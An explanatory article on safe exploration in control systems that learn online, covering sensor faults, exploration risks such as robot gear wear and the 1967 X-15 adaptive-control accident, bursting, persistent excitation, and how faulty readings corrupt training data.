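# Safe exploration in control systems that learn online: faulty sensors, noisy measurements and bounded policy parameters

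## What is a controller that learns while it runs, and how do its sensors fail?

A control system holds a physical quantity near a chosen value by measuring it and acting on it. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and an autopilot controls the heading of a ship. Most control systems follow a rule that an engineer sets at installation and rarely changes. Others keep changing their own rule based on data they collect while running, which is called *online learning*. To learn, such a system must sometimes issue a command partly for the information it will provide. This is called *exploration*, and it can cause damage because the command's result is uncertain. The sensors that supply the data can also be noisy or broken. Researchers in safe exploration look for ways to let a machine learn from its own operation without harming equipment or people.

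### Two loops

Control engineers call the physical system they want to control, such as a chiller or an aircraft, the *plant*. A sensor measures some quantity in the plant, and a rule called the *policy* turns the reading into a command. A motor or valve carries out the command, the plant responds, and the sensor measures again.

In a large building, fans draw air over coils of pipe that carry hot or chilled water, and valves set how much water flows. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives as a representative case a controller that moves the heating and cooling valves to keep the air leaving the unit at 55 °F (about 13 °C) all year. A common policy for this job is a proportional-integral rule, which multiplies the present error by one number and the error accumulated so far by another, then adds the results.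 These two numbers, called *gains*, are the simplest kind of *policy parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a policy. If the policy is a neural network, its parameters are the network's weights, and there may be thousands or far more.

An engineer normally tunes the gains once, when the building opens, but plants change over time. Coils foul, valves wear, and an aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the search for a remedy to the autopilots of the 1950s. High-performance aircraft flew in such varied conditions that constant gains might have limited them to a small part of their possible speeds and altitudes. In 1957 Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. A year later Whitaker and colleagues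 published what became known as the MIT rule, which added a second loop around the ordinary control loop.

The inner loop goes on turning readings into commands. The outer loop computes an error e, the gap between the plant's output and a reference output, and changes a policy parameter θ at the rate

dθ/dt = −k · e · (∂e/∂θ)

where k sets the speed of learning. The derivative ∂e/∂θ gives the direction in which the error grows as θ grows, and the minus sign moves θ the other way, faster when the error is large. The MIT rule turned out to make some systems unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged well behind the measurement, and a good deal of later theory exists to prevent that. The layout itself survived. Annaswamy and Fradkov find the same idea in every adaptive method since.

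The outer loop usually runs more slowly than the inner one. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for chilled-water valves in hotels. Its control cycle takes five minutes, while a program retrains the valve policy every night at 2 a.m. on the day's records mixed with older ones. So far the policy has run only "in shadow", on 104 units. The software logs the valve position it would have commanded, while the building's existing controller still moves the valve.

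In an ordinary control loop, a bad reading produces a bad command, and the harm largely ends when the reading recovers, though it can still be large. In *Fault Injection with Multiple Fault Patterns*, Kiamanesh, Behravan and Obermaisser (2022) simulated a ventilation and heating system in which a faulty carbon dioxide sensor, combined with a faulty heater actuator, raised energy consumption by more than 70%. In a learning controller, a bad reading is also a bad training example, as Ali and colleagues put it, so its effect can outlast the fault.

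### A cooling valve

A very small controller is enough to show both loops. A valve feeds chilled water to a coil, which cools the air passing over it. Opening the valve by a fraction u, between 0 (shut) and 1 (fully open), lowers the air temperature by 10u °C. The target is a drop of 5 °C.

The controller has no access to the true figure of 10. It keeps an estimate of it, E, and that estimate is its only policy parameter. The policy is

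u = 5/E

which would produce exactly the right drop if E were exactly right. A sensor then measures the drop. It could be a thermocouple, a circuit of two metals whose voltage depends on the difference in temperature between its two junctions: with one junction ahead of the coil and one behind it, the instrument measures the drop directly. At the end of the cycle the controller replaces its estimate:

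new E = measured drop / u

If the sensor is perfect and the controller starts with a poor estimate, E = 8, it opens the valve by 5/8 = 0.625. The air cools by 6.25 °C, which is 1.25 °C more than requested. The controller divides 6.25 by 0.625 and gets E = 10. Its next command is u = 0.5, the air cools by 5 °C, and E stays at 10 from then on.

The example is simpler than a real controller in two ways. Both loops run at the same rate, with one command and one update per cycle, and the reading affects the valve only through E. Most real controllers would also correct the valve directly when the air came out too warm. Without that correction, the example tests learning alone, but the test is harsh because no ordinary feedback compensates for a bad estimate.

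### Adaptive control and reinforcement learning

The valve rule is an example of *adaptive control*. The engineer knows the form of the plant (the drop is proportional to the opening) but not the constant of proportionality. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe this as the usual limit of the approach, which handles unknown parameters within a known structure. The valve rule also uses E as if it were the true value, which control theorists call *certainty equivalence*. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, certainty equivalence underlies adaptive control generally, although in practice designers look for a stable controller first and an optimal one later.

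Ship steering was an important early application, with adaptation compensating for the effects of waves, according to *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simple mechanical system, comparable to a single robot joint, whose damping ratio drops from 10 to 0.1 partway through the run, so that it meets much less resistance as it moves. The simulation uses model-reference adaptive control, in which the engineer specifies a well-behaved reference system and the outer loop adjusts the gains until the real plant moves like the reference. The gains changed rapidly when the damping dropped, and the system kept following its target.

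In *reinforcement learning*, the learner receives a number called the reward after each command and changes the policy to raise the total reward over time. It need not estimate any physical quantity. A reinforcement learner controlling the cooling valve might receive a reward equal to minus the squared gap between the drop and 5 °C. Opening the valve by 0.4 or 0.6 would give a reward of −1, and opening it by 0.5 would give 0. With enough trials, the learner finds the right opening without estimating that the temperature drops by 10 °C per unit of opening. During some of those trials, though, anyone relying on the cooling gets too little or too much of it.

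Learning can take many trials. Vernade and colleagues trained a neural-network policy to make a simulated six-jointed robot run. The learner began with 100 random steps, stored its experience in a memory of up to 100,000 entries, and updated the policy from random samples of 256 entries at a time. It needed about 200,000 steps before the robot ran, which takes some computer time in a simulator but would mean a great many falls on a real robot.

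That difference in setting explains much of the difference in culture between reinforcement learning and control theory. Vernade and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning developed in simulators that permit millions of interactions, often without any constraint on stability or safety, and that its researchers judge a method by its score on standard tasks. Control theory developed around physical plants, where a failure breaks something, and its researchers expect a mathematical proof that the system will stay stable. Such a proof holds only where its assumptions hold, and a benchmark score gives no guarantee about conditions outside the benchmark.

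Reinforcement learning and adaptive control overlap, though they use different terms. As evidence, Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1992 paper by Sutton and colleagues titled *Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control*. The methods can also be combined. Vernade and colleagues trained a policy to command a running robot's joint torques directly, then froze its parameters. When they halved the damping in all six joints, the policy did far worse. A second policy, which chose joint angles for a simple low-level controller to turn into torques, did only slightly better while that controller stayed fixed. When adaptive control adjusted the low-level controller during the run, the robot ran properly again. In buildings, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues find that reinforcement learning may tune the gains of an existing control loop, choose the loop's target temperature, or sometimes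 replace the loop altogether.

In its basic form, neither distinguishes a change in the plant from a change in the sensor, which is a safety weakness. If the measured temperature drop shrinks from 5 °C to 4 °C, the valve may have clogged or the thermocouple may have aged, but the update rule performs the same calculation in both cases.

### How sensors fail

Engineers do not agree on names for sensor errors. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues complained of this in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, where they sorted the faults of eight kinds of sensor into five types. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) use ten types in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*. The table lists eight errors, which are enough here, and gives four successive readings that each would produce if the true temperature drop across the cooling coil were a steady 5 °C and nothing else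 were wrong.

| Error | What it does to the reading | Four readings of a true 5 °C drop |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds a random error that averages to zero | 5.3, 4.8, 5.1, 4.8 |
| Outlier (spike) | Adds a rare, large error to a single reading | 5.0, 5.0, 25.0, 5.0 |
| Offset (bias) | Adds a constant, here 1 °C | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 |
| Scale fault | Multiplies the true value, here by 1.25 | 6.25, 6.25, 6.25, 6.25 |
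| Drift | Adds an error that grows slowly, here 0.1 °C per cycle | 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 |
| Stuck reading | Repeats one value whatever the plant does | 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 |
| Missing reading | Leaves a gap | 5.0, none, 5.0, 5.0 |
| Wrong units | Supplies degrees Fahrenheit where the software expects Celsius | 9.0, 9.0, 9.0, 9.0 |

Every sensor has some noise, and electrical interference is a common source. Outliers often come from the wiring. Kiamanesh and colleagues list loose or corroded wires, cracked solder joints and bad connectors among the causes of intermittent faults, which appear, vanish and return. Balaban and colleagues consider these faults the hardest to track because they occur at random and can take the form of any other fault.

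An offset can arise even in an instrument that is working properly. A resistance thermometer passes a current through a fine platinum wire, whose resistance rises with temperature. The current warms the wire slightly, so the reading is too high. A thermocouple can read too low if the bond between its junction and a hot surface deteriorates, because the junction is then cooler than the surface. Scale faults have similar mechanical causes. Balaban and colleagues mention thermocouple leads whose thickness changes, which changes their resistance, and force-sensing crystals that come partly unglued and so receive only part of the force.

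Drift usually comes from ageing. Long exposure to high temperatures can shift a resistance thermometer's readings by several degrees a year, too slowly to notice from day to day. A drift that stops leaves an offset behind (*Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring*, 2026). The same cause can produce different faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies thermal stress as a hardware fault when it deforms a sensor's structure and as a calibration fault when it slowly shifts the sensor's calibration. For a learning controller, the cause matters less than the pattern of the readings, because the controller receives only the readings.

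Dirt may cause a stuck reading. *Current Status and Prospects of Research on Sensor Fault Diagnosis* gives the example of a clogged pressure sensor. Missing readings often result from delays in transmitting data or synchronising several data streams, rather than from a sensor fault. If the software records a missing reading as zero, it creates a false reading. Ali and colleagues avoid this in their hotels by filling a missing target temperature with the last forecast for that unit.

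Using the wrong units is a human error, and an easy one to make in a field that uses both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, for example, quote one heating set-point as 69.8 °F and another as 20 °C. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies it by 1.8 and adds 32, so a mix-up looks like a scale fault combined with an offset. For a temperature drop, the 32 cancels out, so a drop of 5 °C is a drop of 9 °F.

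Four rows of the table each repeat one plausible number. The readings alone don't show which fault is present, or whether there is one. The faults can be told apart only if the true drop changes. At a true drop of 2 °C, the sensor with the offset would read 3.0, the one with the scale fault 2.5, the one in the wrong units 3.6, and the stuck one still 3.2. Brandt and colleagues point out more generally that a corrupted measurement can mislead while staying within its valid physical range. Such errors are not always small. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) collects figures from the aerospace literature that include constant biases of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value and scale factors between 0.3 and 0.7, so a sensor that reads 25% high is well within the range that engineers plan for.

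### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Metrology, the science of measurement, classifies errors by how they vary across repeated measurements. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's standard vocabulary, calls an error *random* if it varies unpredictably and *systematic* if it stays constant or varies predictably. It notes that the expected value of a random error is generally assumed to be zero.

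If each reading is the true value x plus a constant offset b plus noise, the average of n readings is x + b + (the average of the noise). If the noise in one reading has standard deviation σ, and the noise in different readings is independent, the noise in the average has standard deviation σ/√n. Averaging more readings therefore reduces the noise but not the offset b.

If a sensor has an offset of 1 °C and noise with a standard deviation of 1 °C, a single reading of a true 5 °C drop will typically fall between 5 and 7 °C. The average of 100 readings will be about 6 °C, give or take 0.1 °C, and the average of 10,000 will be about 6 °C, give or take 0.01 °C. More readings reduce the scatter in the average but leave the 1 °C error, so an engineer who judged the sensor by its scatter would grow more confident in a wrong number. As the JCGM notes, a systematic error can be corrected if it is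 known. The correction here is to subtract 1 °C, while for a sensor that reads 1.25 times the true value it is to divide by 1.25. Detecting the error requires information beyond the repeated readings, such as a second sensor or a calibration against a reference.

Scale faults, wrong units and drift are systematic errors too. A stuck reading behaves like a systematic error whose size depends on how far the plant has moved from the stuck value. Outliers cancel in the long run only if they fall equally often above and below the true value, and a sensor with a loose wire that drops the signal to zero always reads too low. Even one outlier can shift a short average a lot, so the 25.0 in the table pulls the mean of its four readings up to 10.

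The square-root rule also requires the errors to be independent. If the same electrical disturbance affects fifty readings in a row, those fifty carry little more information than one, and the rule overstates the gain in accuracy. Brandt and colleagues stress that real sensor failures are often correlated in time.

Engineers can add protections at different points between the sensor reading and the command. A *batch* is a set of readings that a controller collects under one unchanged policy and uses for a single update, so that random errors can cancel before they affect the policy parameters. A *parameter bound* is a limit that a policy parameter may not cross, regardless of the data. For example, Vernade and colleagues kept one gain of their running robot between −0.3 and 0.3. A *safety filter* checks each command before it reaches the plant and changes any that would lead to an unsafe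 state, without altering the policy.

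## Why is exploration risky on a physical system, and why can it not simply be switched off?

The controller learned the cooling valve's one unknown number without exploring, because the commands that cool the air also supply the data. Most plants have several unknown numbers, and steady operation can leave some of them undetermined. A better setting may also lie outside the plant's normal operating range. To learn those numbers or find that setting, the controller has to issue commands that its current task does not require.

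Exploratory commands make control less accurate even when nothing breaks. Suppose the valve is at the correct opening, 0.5, and the controller probes by 0.1 in each direction. At 0.6 the air cools by 6 °C and at 0.4 by 4 °C, so each probe puts the temperature 1 °C off target. The two errors average to zero, but the room is still too cold during one probe and too warm during the other.

A smaller probe costs less and teaches less, because the noise in the sensor stays the same size. Suppose the controller takes N readings, half with the valve opened δ further than usual and half with it opened δ less, and works out from the difference how strongly the valve cools. If one reading has noise of standard deviation σ, the result has a standard error of

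σ / (δ√N)

With noise of 1 °C, finding the true figure of 10 to within about 0.5 takes 400 readings with probes of 0.1 and 1,600 with probes of 0.05. A noisy sensor therefore makes exploration more dangerous even if its errors average to zero, because the probes must be larger or continue for longer.

### How trying things out does damage

The simplest accident is to cross a limit before anyone knows where it is. If the equipment in the room overheats whenever the drop falls below 4.3 °C, and nobody has entered that figure in the software, the probe at 0.4 reveals the limit only by overheating the equipment. Staying far from every limit is safe but often wasteful. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues wanted to run a Google server floor close to its upper bounds on temperature and air pressure, because that uses the least fan power and water.

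A learner may also try out a whole policy, and a bad policy can make the control loop unstable. In Thompson sampling, a family of methods, the learner picks a plausible model of the plant at random and controls the plant as if that model were true. Lazic and colleagues warn that most such methods make unrealistic assumptions about stability and can send the plant further and further from its target in the early stages. This can happen quickly, because in an unstable loop each error produces a larger one. More data does not always help. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, points out that a model learned from a plant is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. An update that improves performance in the model can therefore make the real loop unstable.

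Some exploratory actions cannot be undone, such as a robot walking off a ledge. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012 that a learner should consider only policies that keep a return to the starting state possible. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) note in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* that this requires a model of the plant whose uncertainty is known. However, the learner may be exploring in order to obtain such a model.

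Finally, exploration can wear out a machine without exceeding any limit. Rapid reversals of a motor or valve strain its moving parts, even though each command is harmless on its own.

### A robot that wears out its gears

Koryakovskiy and colleagues measured this wear for Leo, a small two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology. Leo can learn to walk by first observing a preprogrammed controller and then improving on it. If it learns from scratch instead, its gearboxes last about five minutes. The motors keep changing direction, and each time the aluminium teeth of the last gear strike the teeth of the adjoining gear from the other side.

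The team ran the comparison in a simulator to avoid damaging the real robot. About thirty times a second, the learner chose three motor voltages, each from seven values between −10.7 and 10.7 volts. The team tested nine ways of choosing the voltages, running each 50 times. They counted falls and calculated metal fatigue from the torque at each reversal. A fatigue value of 1 means that the gear is due to fail, so a total of 79 corresponds to about 79 worn-out gears. The table gives the averages for six of the nine methods.

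| How the learner chose each voltage | Gears worn out | Falls | Reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the value with the best estimated result | 69 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| The same, with a completely random value 5% of the time | 79 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| Only the previous value or one step from it | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| Up to two steps from the previous value | 4.9 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
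| Best estimate plus a slowly varying random term | 58 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| Slowly varying term and the one-step limit together | 2.9 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

Limiting the voltage to one step at a time nearly eliminated gear wear, but the robot fell more often than with occasional random values. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that catching a stumble may require a sudden reversal, which the limit prevents. Allowing two steps reduced falls and increased wear, which fits that explanation. The slowly varying random term produced by far the best walking, but about eight times as many falls as the first method. No method had both the least wear and the fewest falls, so the choice depends on whether a robot's gears or its body is more fragile.

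Switching exploration off did not prevent damage. The learner in the first row never took a deliberately exploratory action, yet it wore out about 69 gears and fell nearly 2,000 times. (The gear figure is uncertain by 34 either way, so it does not differ reliably from the 79 in the second row.) Its early estimates were poor, and acting on poor estimates damages a robot.

The simulation's fatigue figure excludes damage from falls and hard footsteps, and the robot trained with the slowly varying term learned to lift its legs high and bring them down fast. However, Meijdam had already shown at Delft in 2013 that limiting voltage changes lengthens the life of the real motor.

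### The X-15 accident of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Its tail surfaces steered it by pushing against the air, which worked well at low altitude but hardly at all at the top of a high flight, where small thrusters took over. A control system that damps unwanted rotation needs a gain, here the number of degrees the tail moves for each degree per second of rotation. The aircraft wobbles if the gain is too low, but if it is too high, the corrections overshoot and the loop starts to oscillate. The right gain changes enormously with air density.

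Two of the three X-15s let the pilot select the gains. The third had an adaptive system, the Honeywell MH-96, that found them by trial. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the calculation as

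y = |filtered control signal| − k

where the filter passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. When y was positive the gain went down, and when it was negative the gain went up. This is exploration in a very pure form, a search for the stability limit that went on throughout every flight. The system needed no measurements of the air and no accurate aerodynamic model, and pilots generally rated it as highly as the ordinary system or higher, especially on re-entry.

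The search depended on detecting oscillation in one signal, though, and that signal was not always reliable. Electrical noise, turbulence or a busy pilot could look like instability, which made the gain drop too low. NASA describes a case in which electrical noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched to manual thrusters. On two flights, large commands instead saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose too high and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

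The gain was also high during re-entry. It was at its maximum at the top of a flight, where the tail had almost no air to push against, and it should have fallen as the air thickened on the way down. But the mechanical linkage had slack in it, and until a disturbance was large enough to take up that slack, no oscillation appeared and the gain stayed at its maximum. NASA found that the system spent most of its time away from the ideal gain, usually without the pilot noticing.

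On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 to 266,000 feet with a full schedule of experiments. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe on the right wingtip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had tested the probe for high-altitude conditions, because the programme did not require such tests for equipment not critical to the flight. Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. Then, while he rocked the wings for an experiment, the nose began to drift slowly to the right. A minute after his first report, he reported that the pitch and roll dampers had dropped out.

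Adams then took manual control of the thrusters with a second stick. His main attitude display was in a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally, but his control movements fit the normal mode, so he had probably misread it. The procedure also required him to switch off the adaptive system, which he seems to have forgotten to do. Ground controllers had seen erratic data and acknowledged his reports but kept telling him that he was in good shape, the last time 36 seconds before he radioed that he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and a speed near Mach 5.

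After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive system entered a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when one saturated them, they could not respond to commands for the other. The aircraft broke up seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams died.

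Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They also list the system's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. But they think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble, and that switching off the adaptive system would probably have prevented the oscillation. Sources disagree about the role of disorientation. NASA's description of its book *Breaking the Mishap Chain* presents Adams's history of vertigo as a contributing cause. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation and found no evidence that vertigo affected him during the climb or the experiments. There is better evidence that he misread the display. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues,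 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, but most of what went wrong lay outside that system.

In 2008, Dydek and colleagues tried to reproduce the accident in simulation. They modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. Much like the real aircraft, the simulated one drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the flight, entered a spin and developed a limit cycle. Unlike the real aircraft, it did not roll too far. It also never recovered from the spin, probably because the simulation had no pilot to attempt a recovery. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft survived the same failure. This controller accounted for the limits on the tail surfaces' movement and did not adapt to the part of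 the error caused by reaching those limits. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) develops the analysis further.

Dydek and colleagues also say that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller, but their simulation does not support so broad a claim. They modelled the fault as damage to a control surface, while the real fault also corrupted the signals that the pilot and the control system relied on. A controller that copes with a damaged control surface may still fail when its data are wrong. Even so, NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive control system for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15.

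### What happens when the commands stop varying

After an accident like this, an engineer might prefer a controller that holds its commands steady and learns only from normal operation. But such a controller can suffer from *bursting*, in which a loop that has run quietly for a long time suddenly starts to oscillate, then settles without intervention. Anderson includes bursting among the failures that, in his view, justified practitioners' distrust of adaptive control.

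The cooling valve can show how it happens if the air responds gradually, which adds a second unknown. In each cycle the temperature drop y now changes by

change in y = b·u − a·y

Here b is the strength of the valve's effect and a is the rate at which the effect fades. Their true values are b = 5 and a = 0.5. At a constant opening u, the drop y settles where its change is zero, at y = (b/a)·u = 10u, as before.

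The controller keeps an estimate of each number, written b̂ and â. It chooses the opening that, according to these estimates, will bring the drop to 5 °C in the next cycle:

u = (5 − (1 − â)·y) / b̂

While all is well, the valve stays at 0.5 and the drop at 5 °C. Every cycle then supplies the same equation, 0.5b − 5a = 0, which reduces to b = 10a. The true pair (b = 5, a = 0.5) satisfies it, but so does the pair b = 2, a = 0.2. The data determine the ratio of the two numbers and nothing else. Noise nudges the estimates all the time. If the ratio goes wrong, the predictions go wrong and the learner corrects it. If both estimates shrink together, the predictions stay right and nothing pulls the estimates back. (A lasting disturbance can also push the estimates steadily one way, which is a common form of parameter drift.)

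The loop's stability depends on the separate values. Putting the controller's command into the true plant, with b̂ = 10â, gives

next gap = (1 − a/â) × present gap

where the gap is the distance between the drop and 5 °C. With the correct estimate, â = 0.5, the factor is zero and any gap disappears in one cycle. At â = 0.3 the factor is about −0.67, so the temperature swings from side to side but settles. Below â = 0.25 the factor passes −1 and every swing is larger than the last. At â = 0.2 it is −1.5, and a chance gap of 0.1 °C grows to more than 1 °C within six cycles.

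The swings also provide the missing information. Suppose the estimates have reached b̂ = 2 and â = 0.2 when the drop is 5.1 °C. The controller sets the valve to 0.46, and the drop changes by −0.25 °C, to 4.85 °C. This gives the equation 0.46b − 5.1a = −0.25, which together with b = 10a has only one solution, a = 0.5 and b = 5. A single reading would therefore correct the estimates if the sensor were perfect, but with a noisy sensor the swings have to grow until they stand out from the noise, so a noisier sensor means a larger burst. Once the estimates are right, the swings die down, the commands stop varying, and the slow wandering starts again.

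### Persistent excitation

The condition that rules bursting out in this example is called *persistent excitation*. For each cycle i, put the quantities that multiply the unknowns into a vector, here φᵢ = (uᵢ, −yᵢ). The commands are persistently exciting if there are a number of cycles N and a positive number α such that, in every stretch of N consecutive cycles and for every vector v of length 1,

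Σ (v · φᵢ)² ≥ α

The vector v represents a combination of errors in the estimates, and v · φᵢ is the prediction error they would cause in cycle i. The condition therefore requires every possible combination to cause at least a fixed amount of prediction error within every N cycles. At a constant opening of 0.5, φ is always (0.5, −5). Errors in the proportion 10 to 1 give 10 × 0.5 − 1 × 5 = 0, so they never affect the predictions, and these are the errors that grew into the burst. The original valve had only one unknown, multiplied by u, so it met the condition whenever the valve stayed open by some minimum amount.

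Moving the valve once and leaving it there is not enough. Once the drop has settled at 6 °C with the valve at 0.6, the new equation again reduces to b = 10a. The information comes while the temperature is changing. One cycle after the valve moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the drop has risen only to 5.5 °C, and that reading determines both numbers. A thorough experiment at installation is also not enough if the learner gradually discards old data, because the condition applies to every stretch of N cycles for as long as learning continues.

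Exploration conflicts with the purpose of most controllers, which is to hold something steady. An operator can avoid this conflict by switching off both exploration and learning, since fixed estimates cannot drift. But the resulting fixed controller will not adapt when a coil fouls or a valve wears. Steady commands also make it harder to tell one sensor fault from another.

### Three hours of exploration in a data centre

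In a study published in 2018, Lazic and colleagues tested how much deliberate exploration is worth on a working plant. The server floor had dozens of cooling units, each with a fan and a chilled-water valve. Starting from a model that predicted no change at all, their system moved every fan and valve at random for about three hours, according to the rule

u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v))

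Every 30 seconds, the software drew a step v uniformly at random between −Δ and Δ and added it to the current command. The minimum and maximum then kept the result within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. If there are no records of past operation, the researchers suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually. The limit Δ on each step protects the hardware from wear, much as the one-step limit protected Leo's gears. If the cooling valve had a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and steps of up to 0.05, a step of +0.04 from 0.58 would give 0.62, which the maximum would reduce to 0.6. Staying within this range would keep the temperature drop between 4 and 6 °C.

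Each fan and valve moves independently, so the learner can separate the effect of one unit from that of its neighbours. The rule also uses no sensor readings, so a broken sensor cannot push exploration outside the safe range, though its bad readings can still spoil the learned model. However, the rule limits commands, not temperatures, so if the chilled water arrives warmer than it ever has before, a valve opening within the safe range may cool too little. A safety filter would instead check the predicted result of each command.

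Lazic and colleagues then built two rival models. One learned from a week of ordinary logs recorded under the existing controllers. The other learned from three hours of data, 1/56 as much, in which the system did not explore and always issued the command that looked best on its current estimates. Each model then controlled the floor for about a day, and the team compared the cost of fan power and water when temperature and pressure were on target.

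| Data used for learning | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
| A week of ordinary logs | 117.9 |
| Three hours without exploration | 140.4 |

The ordinary logs came from controllers that held the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset from the temperature of the incoming water. A model could fit such data by learning that offset, or by predicting that nothing changes, without learning what the valves do. The third model was trained on a wider range of commands than the logs contained, but control with it still cost 27% more than with the first. Like the valve rule, it relied on certainty equivalence, and Lazic and colleagues note that this method can get stuck on a wrong model.

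Each model was tested for only one day, and the incoming water was somewhat warmer on the third model's day. However, the three costs ranked in the same order in all four combinations of cooler or warmer water and lighter or heavier server load. The figures exclude the cost of the three hours of exploration. The researchers estimated a saving of about 9% compared with the existing controllers, part of which came from running slightly closer to the limits.

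After the exploration phase, the system updated its model only when a prediction missed by more than twice its usual error, so that long stretches of steady readings would not outweigh the informative data. Renewed exploration might eventually be necessary for rare conditions or gradual drift, but the study did not test it. A sensor with a loose wire also causes large prediction errors, so under this rule the system would skip the ordinary readings and learn from the faulty ones. Using the median of each local group of temperature and pressure sensors gave Lazic and colleagues some protection against this, because a single failed sensor can usually shift the median only a little.

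## How does a faulty reading become a bad training example?

A learning controller uses each reading both as the situation in which it chooses its next command and as the result of its previous command. If it calculates its reward from the same sensor, the reading determines the reward too. One wrong reading can therefore corrupt three parts of the training data. It also leads to a command that the controller would not otherwise have issued, and the plant's response to that command becomes the next piece of data.

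Suppose the cooling valve is at 0.5 and the controller's estimate E is correct at 10, so the air cools by 5 °C, but a spike makes the sensor report 25 °C of cooling. From this bad example, the controller calculates E = 25/0.5 = 50. It then sets the valve to only 5/50 = 0.1, and the air cools by 1 °C, far less than the 4.3 °C needed to keep the equipment in the room from overheating. The sensor is working again by then, so the controller divides 1 by 0.1 and returns to E = 10 after one cycle of too little cooling.

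Recovery is quick because this rule discards its old estimate at every update. Most learners move only part of the way towards each new result, and the fraction they move is the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same spike raises E from 10 to 14, and the drop falls to 3.6 °C instead of 1 °C. But the error in E lasts longer because it shrinks by only a tenth per cycle, so the drop stays below 4.3 °C for nine cycles.

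### Sensor spikes and pushes on a walking robot

A robot's action also affects what happens several steps later, so a learner has to credit actions with delayed results. In *The Effects of Large Disturbances on On-Line Reinforcement Learning*, Schuitema, Caarls and colleagues studied how outliers disturb this process. They worked at Delft, where Leo was built for the same purpose, but simulated a much simpler walker with two straight, weightless legs and a hinge at the hip. The learner read two angles and their rates of change, and every 0.2 seconds it chose one of 15 accelerations for the swinging leg.

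The learner used *temporal-difference learning*. It kept an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, where the state is the robot's situation according to its sensors. After each step it calculated

δ = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and then added α · δ to Q(s, a). Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α is the learning rate, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the next state has a higher value than the learner expected, δ is positive and the estimate for the earlier action goes up. An action thus gets much of its credit from the state that follows it, and a wrong reading of that state gives it the wrong credit.

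Suppose the walker is in a state with an estimated value of 50, but a spike in the hip sensor makes it look like a state with a value of 10. With γ = 0.99, the update for the previous action is 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 too low. One step later the sensor reads correctly again, and the walker seems to have jumped from a poor state to a good one, so the second update is 40 too high. In the basic method, the first error lowers the estimate for the previous action, and the second raises the estimate for a state that the walker never entered.

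The Delft learner also used *eligibility traces*, which apply each update to earlier actions as well, with a weight that falls by a factor γλ at every step back. The team set λ to 0.92, so the second error reached the previous action with a weight of 0.99 × 0.92, or about 0.91. The total error for that action is then

−39.6 + 0.91 × 40 ≈ −3.2

which is 92% smaller than the first error alone. In general the remainder is γ(1 − λ) times the difference between the false and true values, and it disappears as λ approaches 1. This cancellation requires the reward to stay correct. The walker earned 50 points per metre, lost 50 for a fall and lost 1 for every action, so a false hip angle usually left the reward unchanged.

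The false reading also produces an unsuitable acceleration. Schuitema and colleagues point out that this is no worse than an exploratory action. The learner already chose actions at random, 5% of the time at first and 1% after 30 simulated hours.

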